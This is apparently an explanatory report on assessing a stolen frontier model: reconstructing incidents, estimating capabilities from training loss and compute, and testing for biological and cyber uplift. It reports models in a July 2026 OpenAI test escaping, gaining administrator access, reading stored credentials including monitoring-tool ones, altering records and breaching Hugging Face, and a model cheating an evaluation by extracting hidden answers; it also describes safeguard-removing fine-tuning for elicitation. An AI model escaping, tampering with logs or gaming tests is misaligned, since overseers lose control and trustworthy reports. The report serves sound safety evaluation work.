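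The OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which models under test escaped, is the best recent evidence of how long an AI developer takes to reconstruct events inside its own systems. Nobody has reported a theft of weights in that incident. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 20 | The earliest related activity that OpenAI later traced |
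| May 26 | Around this date, an internal team noticed some unauthorised activity by the models |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to more of it, but they let the test continue |
| July 8–13 | The models reached the internet and then broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a security incident |
| July 19 | A new alert prompted OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face break-in |
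| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role |
| July 23 | By this date, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the internal model family |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main internal model involved |
| July 29 | OpenAI found and shut down a further checkpoint from the same family |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its full report |

An alert uncovered the main intrusion 11 days after it began, and OpenAI published a full account 38 days after the alert. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it connected the two incidents within about a day.

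OpenAI had looked into related activity before and misjudged its extent. On July 5 staff opened a security incident and found that the models had gained administrator access to an internal system. They rebuilt the system, and the cyber tests resumed on July 7, the day before the main intrusion began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports missed warnings in May and June. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

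The checkpoint found on July 29 is probably the most useful detail for assessing a theft. OpenAI was searching its own computers for its own models, with the whole company mobilised, and still missed one that was getting little use. It later moved copies of the family's checkpoints from their original research locations to restricted storage. A developer trying to work out which checkpoint a thief had copied would first need a complete list of its checkpoints and their locations, which it might not have.

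OpenAI's report discusses locking down the weights, but doesn't say whether the models had access to them or whether investigators checked. The lockdown could have been a precaution to stop anyone from running the models again. The report doesn't mention a theft of weights, but this is only weak evidence that none occurred.

Investigators also have some reason to be cautious about the records. Axios reports that the models read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Nothing published shows that the models used these credentials to tamper with the tool. After a theft, though, investigators would want to compare the tool's records with a separate copy that the intruder could not have changed.

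OpenAI had also brought in outsiders to examine how the models behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They planned one two-day visit to OpenAI but went back twice, first because they had questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data and then because the data were incomplete. They spent six days there in all.

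They received about 1,300 records of individual runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the models had exchanged. The data was missing some activity but was still far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI systems that were often unreliable. They found that the models had altered small parts of some records, though OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors.

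OpenAI was still conducting its own inquiry during the visits, and it had the right to redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues said that, except where they noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

Their review concentrated on July 7 to 13 and excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which an investigator would most want to examine to find out whether an intruder had come near the weights. OpenAI also had not published the exact instructions it gave the models, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

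A weight theft could be easier or harder to reconstruct. A human thief might leave fewer traces than hundreds of models working at once, so investigators would have less to read but also less evidence to find. Hugging Face helped OpenAI match stolen credentials, and OpenAI could also read its models' written reasoning, which a thief would not provide.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough outside investigation would need, among other things, the ability to run the models involved, complete records of what they did, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data. These would help explain why a model misbehaved. To find out which weights a thief had copied, investigators would also need the storage and network logs, which the developer would have to preserve from the first day.

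## Estimating capabilities from training records

Once investigators have narrowed the theft to one or a few checkpoints, the developer can estimate within hours what the model can do, before running any tests. It already has records of how much computation went into training the model, how well the model predicts text, what post-training it has had, and how earlier models in the same family performed on tests. Only those test results are directly about danger, but the records can at least suggest whether the stolen model is weaker than systems anyone can download or stronger than anything the developer has tested.

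### Compute and loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common approximation for pretraining is six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would therefore need about 10²⁴ operations. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count.

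Training compute is easy to look up, but an assessor who knows only that figure will miss improvements in data and methods, which let the same amount of compute produce a more capable model every year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with open recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared them on fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

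*The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices of open models to estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If training efficiency improves at the same rate, a model trained today performs about as well as one trained a year ago with three times the compute. A year-old chart of ability against compute would therefore underestimate the newer model's ability.

Small experiments may also understate what a leading developer has gained, because some improvements help much more in large training runs (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

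Pretraining loss is closer to what an assessor wants to know, because it measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) gives the example of a model that is given "I really like" and assigns some probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 10% gives 2.3. The average over many tokens is the model's loss, also called its log-perplexity. Developers track loss throughout training, so they probably have a figure for the stolen checkpoint or a nearby one.

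In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict, and that the other methods mostly harness it. The post also made public OpenAI's loss figures since GPT-3.5. The table takes these figures from a Chinese summary, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), and converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token.

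| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to one long-standing mathematical problem after another |
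| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | A forecast: new abilities that nobody yet has tests for |

A change of seven percentage points separates GPT-4 from a model that solves famous open problems. Later gains in ability may come from even smaller changes. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this text, and according to 杨's summary, Pachocki warns that near that limit a tiny improvement could bring a large gain in ability.

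OpenAI also matched abilities to losses only after building the models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The developer of a stolen checkpoint with a loss of 0.72 would have good reason to think it was stronger than any earlier model in the table, but could not say whether it was better at designing pathogens.

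Without further adjustment, loss figures can also be compared only within one developer's records, because developers split text into tokens differently and measure loss on different text.

A low loss is also better evidence that a model is capable than a high loss is that it isn't. Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable.

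### Post-training and earlier models

Models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability after further training. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), accepts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

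The developer needs to look up which tasks it rewarded in post-training, and for how long. These records can suggest where the model's abilities are concentrated. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure used programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

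A developer that has spent months rewarding a model for breaking into practice networks should suspect from the first hour of the assessment that the model has strong cyber abilities. The training records would be much less useful for estimating its abilities in biology.

A stolen base model may have no post-training on record, and the thief will do that training. Ivanov offers a way to estimate how capable the resulting model is likely to be. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability. His formula used only the base model's loss and the finished model's release date. It accounted for 90% of the variation in scores among the same 19 models used to fit it.

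At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. That was about half as fast as the best open models were improving. The trend comes from different models rather than one base model retrained repeatedly, so it may include improvements a thief couldn't add later. It still suggests that a stolen base model could become more dangerous over time, because the thief can apply better post-training methods as researchers publish them.

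Scores from earlier models in the same family give a useful check. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2 the following February. A straight line through those scores would have put GPT-5.4 Pro, released a month later, at about 157. It scored 158.6, a small miss given the uncertainty in each score.

The trend within a model family can also break. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. A forecast made just before Anthropic's change would have underestimated its next models, even if it had drawn on all of Anthropic's earlier ones. The data for individual companies are sparse, but such a break would be likely in a stolen model that was the first to use a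 new training method.

None of these is a measurement of danger, so the safest use of the family record in the first report is as a lower limit.

The developer can look for its most capable fully tested model that has a higher loss than the stolen model and similar or weaker post-training. With comparable training, the stolen model can probably match the tested model's dangerous abilities. The model family's records don't give an upper limit on the stolen model's abilities.

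### The capability boundary method

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, developed a more formal way to estimate the upper end. They asked how well a model can score after good post-training, given the compute that went into its base model. They call the answer a capability boundary, and they fit a separate one for each benchmark:

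q(z) = y₀ + L · sigmoid(a + b·z)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so 10²⁴ operations gives z = 24. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The score starts near y₀ for models with very little compute and levels off at y₀ + L, which cannot exceed 1. The parameter a shifts the curve left or right, and b sets how steeply it rises. Since b cannot be negative, more compute never lowers the predicted score.

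Because z is a logarithm, a checkpoint from halfway through pretraining has a z only 0.3 lower than the finished model's. Assessors should therefore be cautious about assuming that a half-trained model is half as capable.

The curve follows the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with that much compute do not exceed. This is a reasonable worst case because it is close to the best that people have achieved but does not depend on a single odd result. An average could understate what the thief can achieve, because it includes many models with mediocre post-training and the thief may be good at post-training. The highest score on record would be a poor guide because Zhang and colleagues found outliers in every model family.

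They fitted the curve with a penalty that is much larger for models above it than for models equally far below it. Apart from some smoothing, a model that scores 0.10 above the curve adds 0.098 to the penalty, while one that scores 0.10 below adds only 0.002. Minimising the total pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models lie above it.

The data cover about 5,000 existing checkpoints and 2,000 newly evaluated ones, from 2022 to 2026. The table gives the estimated boundaries at 10²⁴ operations.

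| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | Whether the curve held for newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 0.83 | Mostly, with some early drift |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 0.70 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 0.54 | No, newer models exceeded it |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.42 | Yes |
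| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 0.54 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 0.56 | Yes |

To check whether the curves stayed valid, Zhang and colleagues divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a curve to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a good result, although as many as 4% of new models could score above the curve instead of the intended 2%.

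Compute explains only part of this success. Across all six benchmarks, the curve's coverage differed from its target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that did not use compute.

Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept scoring higher with the same compute. Reinforcement learning works especially well when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics. A computer can also check the results of many hacking tasks, so a boundary for cyber abilities might go out of date just as quickly. Nobody appears to have published a cyber boundary that could be used to test this.

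The comparison between base models and finished ones is also useful when a model is stolen before post-training. Base models already came close to the boundary on tests of knowledge such as MMLU-Pro, but fell well below it on mathematics and instruction-following. A thief's post-training would therefore probably add little to a stolen base model's knowledge but greatly improve its ability to use it. Base models trained with more compute also sometimes scored lower than those trained with less, while the boundary after post-training rose much more consistently. In the first hours after a theft, compute may therefore be a better guide to a base model's potential than the developer's raw test scores.

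### Where the boundary fails for a stolen frontier model

None of the six benchmarks measures danger. GPQA comes closest because it includes biology and chemistry, but a model could answer exam questions well and still be unable to help someone troubleshoot failed laboratory work. A model might also have a dangerous skill that barely affects its general scores, especially if the thief trained it for that skill.

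The same method could work with dangerous-capability tests in place of ordinary benchmarks, but it would require results from many models. Zhang and colleagues reduced this requirement with an algorithm that chooses which models to test. It recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the evaluation budget, and with as little as 5% on some tasks. A large developer or a government testing body could perhaps build such curves before a theft, but it would still need enough strong models to fit the upper end.

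The data come mostly from models whose weights anyone can download. This is useful because many people have tried to improve those models, as a thief would. But the 98th percentile of that group may be well below what a government laboratory could achieve. Zhang and colleagues warn that the true boundary could be higher if the data under-represent a model family or training method that consistently does better. The most advanced developers keep their best methods private, and a thief who took the training code as well as the weights might get those methods too.

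Extrapolation is probably the most serious problem. Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only within the range of compute that both periods covered, but leading models lie beyond the fitted range. A model that used a trillion weights for every token and trained on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations by the approximation above, or 120 times the compute in the table.

Curves that agree on the available data can disagree widely at that scale. In an invented example, two curves both have y₀ = 0.05, but one has L = 0.70 and b = 2 and the other has L = 0.95 and b = 1.5, with a chosen for each so that the score at 10²⁴ operations is 0.54. At 10²³ operations they predict 0.22 and 0.23, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data. At 10²⁶ they predict 0.74 and 0.96. The same problem arises with any S-shaped curve when few models are near its top.

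Even a correct prediction of 0.96 would be of limited use, because once models get nearly every question right, the benchmark cannot show how much more capable one is than another.

### The acceleration in pretraining loss

Extrapolation from OpenAI's loss record recently went wrong. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses OpenAI's measurements of 13 models on the same unseen text, taken from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After the trend changed in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes a still stronger internal model.

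An analyst who used the old trend in February 2026 to predict the loss of a model nine months later would have expected a fall of about 0.02. The new trend gives a fall of about 0.12. The difference of 0.10 is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The exact size of the acceleration is uncertain. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the later fall look sharper. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts Ord's explanation but does not rule it out.

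Ord also objected that OpenAI measured loss on code, because recent models are trained on more of it. Ivanov's results are some evidence against this objection, since his main result hardly changed whether he measured loss on web text, code or a mixture of other material. But he studied open models, and the text that OpenAI used is not public.

The cause is also disputed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was mostly catching up. According to gw, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. gw considers this the leading explanation but does not claim to have proved it. If gw is right, the pace may soon slow and forecasts may improve. If AI is instead speeding up research on training, the next model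 could break the trend again.

The old trend would have misled people assessing the damage in either case. The error matters most to outsiders, such as officials who know roughly when a developer trained the stolen model but have not seen the training records. The developer can look up the loss instead of predicting it. But if the loss is much lower than that of any model the developer has tested, the stolen model may have abilities the developer has never seen, and the old relationship between loss and ability may not continue.

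A sensible first estimate would use the tested abilities of earlier models as its lower end and leave the upper end open. If the stolen model's loss falls between those of two fully tested models with similar post-training, the developer can be more confident in the estimate. If the loss is a record low, a precise estimate of the model's dangerous abilities is probably of little use until the developer has tested its own copy.

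### Forecasting sudden gains in ability

Some abilities appear abruptly during training, even while the loss falls smoothly. An early checkpoint might therefore lack a dangerous ability when it is stolen but gain it after a little more training.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when small language models would develop induction, the ability to notice that a sequence has appeared earlier in the text and continue it in the same way. Before a model can do this, it normally develops a simpler component that looks back at the previous token. Howe used the appearance of that component as a warning.

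In 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting points, the order in which the component appeared almost perfectly matched the order in which induction followed (correlation 0.977). The component typically appeared 975 training steps before induction, or about 15% of the run. Training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

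Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new models. It predicted a 300-step window, and induction appeared within that window in all 10 runs of a wider model and in nine of 10 runs with a different artificial language. The rule raised no false alarms in the six runs Howe had designed to prevent induction from developing.

In a harder test, Howe built a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for a reason other than induction. The rule raised a false alarm in all 10 runs where induction was impossible. Adding a second signal, an early improvement in the model's copying, removed the false alarms. A warning sign may therefore be reliable in one kind of training and useless in another, unless researchers understand why it comes before the ability.

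Across 80 runs with various settings, the warning sign appeared at about 84% of the time it took induction to appear. If the sign appeared at step 50,000, one would expect induction at around step 59,500. With such a rule, one could estimate how much more training a thief would need to give a stolen checkpoint this ability.

Such forecasts have so far been tested only on small models and for an ability whose precursor researchers already knew. Howe also found that the precursor appeared before the ability in three families of public models (Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2), but this confirmed only the order, not the accuracy of forecasts for individual runs. An attempt to find a general warning sign, without specifying the ability in advance, failed when Howe tested it on new runs. Nobody has shown a comparable precursor for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and those abilities probably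 combine many skills that develop at different times.

A developer that continued the same training run after the theft has more direct evidence. It can test its later checkpoints alongside the stolen one to see what further training of the same kind added.

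## Testing the copy the developer still has

The developer has to run the missing tests on its own copy to learn how much the stolen model would help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, because training records can't show this.

Automated benchmarks can probably give scores within a day or two, and experts can give opinions within about a week. Long tasks for AI agents may take several weeks, and studies with human participants can take months. The developer may have to repeat the fast tests on several checkpoints. It needs a well-isolated place to run them because models can escape from tests, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

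### From benchmarks to human studies

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that software gives a model and grades. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes several for biology. The model scored 0.58 on a set of illustrated virology questions, while human experts averaged 0.221. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer tasks about acquiring a virus, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable.

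Even with these scores, Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, and chose to treat it as though it could. It also plans to drop another test, on getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

A high score can also mean that the answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that were made public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

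Experts can ask follow-up questions and notice abilities that no benchmark covers, but they may disagree. Anthropic asked outside specialists to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 helped them with dangerous scenarios. Two chemistry experts thought using it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. With a panel that small, the choice of experts could change the conclusion.

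Anthropic also commissioned a 16-hour exercise in which five PhD-level biologists worked with experts in using language models. They planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered fungus, a defensive task that stood in for weapons work. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. A developer could run a similar exercise soon after a theft, though recruiting and grading would add to the 16 hours.

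Agent tasks test what a model can do when it works alone with tools over a long period. They take longer partly because people have to check how the model got its results. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

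The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. It was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it got 71 hours, with a 95% range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

After a theft, it would be hard to decide quickly how to score tests on which the model cheated. A thief doesn't care whether a model follows the rules, so counting every cheat as a failure could understate the danger. But a model that finds the answer to a test can't necessarily do the task, so counting every cheat as a success could greatly overstate the danger. Someone has to read the records and decide what each attempt shows about the model's abilities.

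Human studies measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it. Uplift is closest to what officials want to know, but it takes by far the longest to measure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 participants did laboratory work in 39 four-hour sessions, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models without their safety filters. The results came out about six months after the last session.

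*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) needed no laboratory, but its group of 10 people without scientific backgrounds still worked on their questions over two months.

Trials can be shorter if participants only have to write a plan. For Claude 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. A developer could run such a trial within weeks of a theft, but it would measure only the quality of written plans, and the average could easily be misleading with so few participants.

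Anthropic sometimes skips uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. The developer of a stolen untested model may not yet know whether the model pushes the frontier.

### How long real evaluations have taken

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that developers and outside evaluators have published, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The table shows some from 2025 and 2026. SecureBio is a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, and the AI Security Institute is a British government body.

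| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days of access |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1 week, including at least 2–3 days of expert probing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
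| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days, for two checkpoints |

These times probably depend more on release dates than on how long good tests take. Apollo Research, which also received Claude Opus 4.6 before release, declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed significant time to develop the experiments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for testing most of the serious risks it covers.

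Outsiders can test a model that the public has never seen. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nearest example, assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. It examined whether the models might act against their developers' wishes, not whether they could help with weapons.

A developer could test the model faster in an emergency, because it can assign more staff and chips and doesn't have to wait for a release candidate. But it may need to retrain the model before the tests are informative.

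OpenAI's assessment of Astra suggests that the harder judgements take weeks even with full access to the model. OpenAI first thought that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber abilities. It concluded that Astra did reach that level after several more weeks of work, which included having the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

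If human studies take months and benchmarks take days, it would be very useful to predict the first from the second. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose doing this by regression. They define uplift, *U*, as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, so a value of 2 means that the model doubles their performance. The prediction is a weighted sum of benchmark scores:

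U ≈ β₁·BM₁ + β₂·BM₂ + … + βₙ·BMₙ

Each BM is a score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from models already tested in human studies. For example, if the weights were 2 for a biology exam and 1 for a test of following instructions, a new model that scored 0.8 and 0.6 would have a predicted uplift of 2.2.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using different benchmarks for each danger, such as coding and exploit-writing for cyberattacks. They would run human studies only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a set limit.

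After a theft, such a formula could give officials an estimate of uplift in the first week. It is only a proposal so far, and there is little data to fit it. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using models for harmful tasks. Only five report uplift ratios, nine in total, and the tasks range from planning an attack to reconstructing a virus. With so few ratios, a formula with several weights could fit them all closely and still predict new cases badly.

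The existing ratios are also inconsistent. Anthropic's first trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, found an uplift of 2.1. A later trial of the same model on the same kind of task found 1.5. The model's benchmark scores would presumably have been the same both times, so no formula based on them could have predicted both results. Researchers will need larger studies that use the same tasks and grading before anyone can trust the regression.

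The formula would have to extrapolate to reach the values that matter most. The nine ratios run from 0.94 to 2.5, but Vaccaro and colleagues give an uplift of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. If people can't do a task at all without the model, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly treat this as a separate warning sign, but an ordinary regression can't use an infinite value.

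Even an accurate forecast would predict performance in a study rather than in an attack. Researchers can't ethically ask people to make real weapons, so they use safer substitute tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether results on a substitute predict results on similar tasks, and suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25. That threshold is low, because it accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

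To test the method most convincingly, researchers would publish a prediction, with a margin of error, before a human study of a new model, then compare it with the result. They would need to do this several times, including for models much stronger than those used to fit the formula. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the method as a way to assess a new minor version of a model, but a stolen frontier model could be a much larger advance over earlier models. For now, a high prediction might be a good reason to start a human study early, but it would be unwise to skip the study because the prediction was low.

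### Testing the model as a thief could use it

A model that still refuses harmful requests can score far below its actual ability. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than half the questions on a test of practical molecular biology, yet did better on those it answered than a newer model did on the whole test. Someone who only counted correct answers could have thought that Opus 4 knew little about the subject.

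Evaluators test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which either never had refusal training or was trained further to comply. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for its expert sessions. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic did not think this changed the conclusions.

After a theft, the developer would ideally make a helpful-only version of the stolen checkpoint. A helpful-only version of an earlier checkpoint would be a reasonable substitute for the first few days.

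If the thief took a base model, the developer would have to post-train its own copy as a competent thief would, then test the result. It may already have done some of this if it kept developing the model after the theft.

Elicitation is the testers' term for drawing out the most a model can do. It includes further training, better prompts, tools such as a web browser, and more computing time for each answer. How much elicitation testers need to do depends on who stole the model. A criminal group might do little more than remove the model's refusals, while a government with its own AI laboratory might do everything the developer could.

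### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out the most useful public exercise of this kind in 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. It would be unable to recall the weights after publication, just as a developer cannot recall stolen ones. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a malicious user and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

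They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning systems, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. The attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues trained the model in two ways. Anti-refusal training rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without reducing its abilities on general benchmarks such as graduate-level science questions. They then used capability training to try to make the model better at the dangerous subjects. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player must break into a system or program to find a hidden piece of text.

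They compared the result with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 1 point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
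| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of four outside biology tests | About the same | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek with a browser |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |
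| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

Fine-tuning greatly raised some biology scores. On the long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one did better than human experts. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, despite extra training on that skill. Most of the improvement in biology came from stopping the refusals and giving the model the browser. These are probably the easiest steps for a thief to copy, so a developer short of time should do them first.

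The cyber training raised the model's score on professional challenges only slightly, by less than the margin of error. The model had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It mostly failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon.

Wallace and colleagues also tried several other ways to improve the cyber scores, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching through published code on their own computers, but an attacker on a live network would probably get caught.

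OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either area, even after this training. Three outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they might have underestimated the model's abilities. Their training dataset was fairly small and left out important skills, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only simple tools, and they did not try further pretraining, which might have restored dangerous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the real tasks, and some had wide margins of error.

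The comparison with other open models has the opposite problem. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. This makes the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss look larger than it probably was.

### How far the gpt-oss result carries over

The reassuring result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about how dangerous a stolen frontier model would be. OpenAI already sold stronger models, and several open models came close to gpt-oss, so its marginal risk was small.

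Fine-tuning might also add more to a stronger model. The cyber training did little for gpt-oss because the model was bad at managing long tasks, and a model without that weakness might benefit much more. And gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so it had less room to improve than a checkpoint stolen before post-training.

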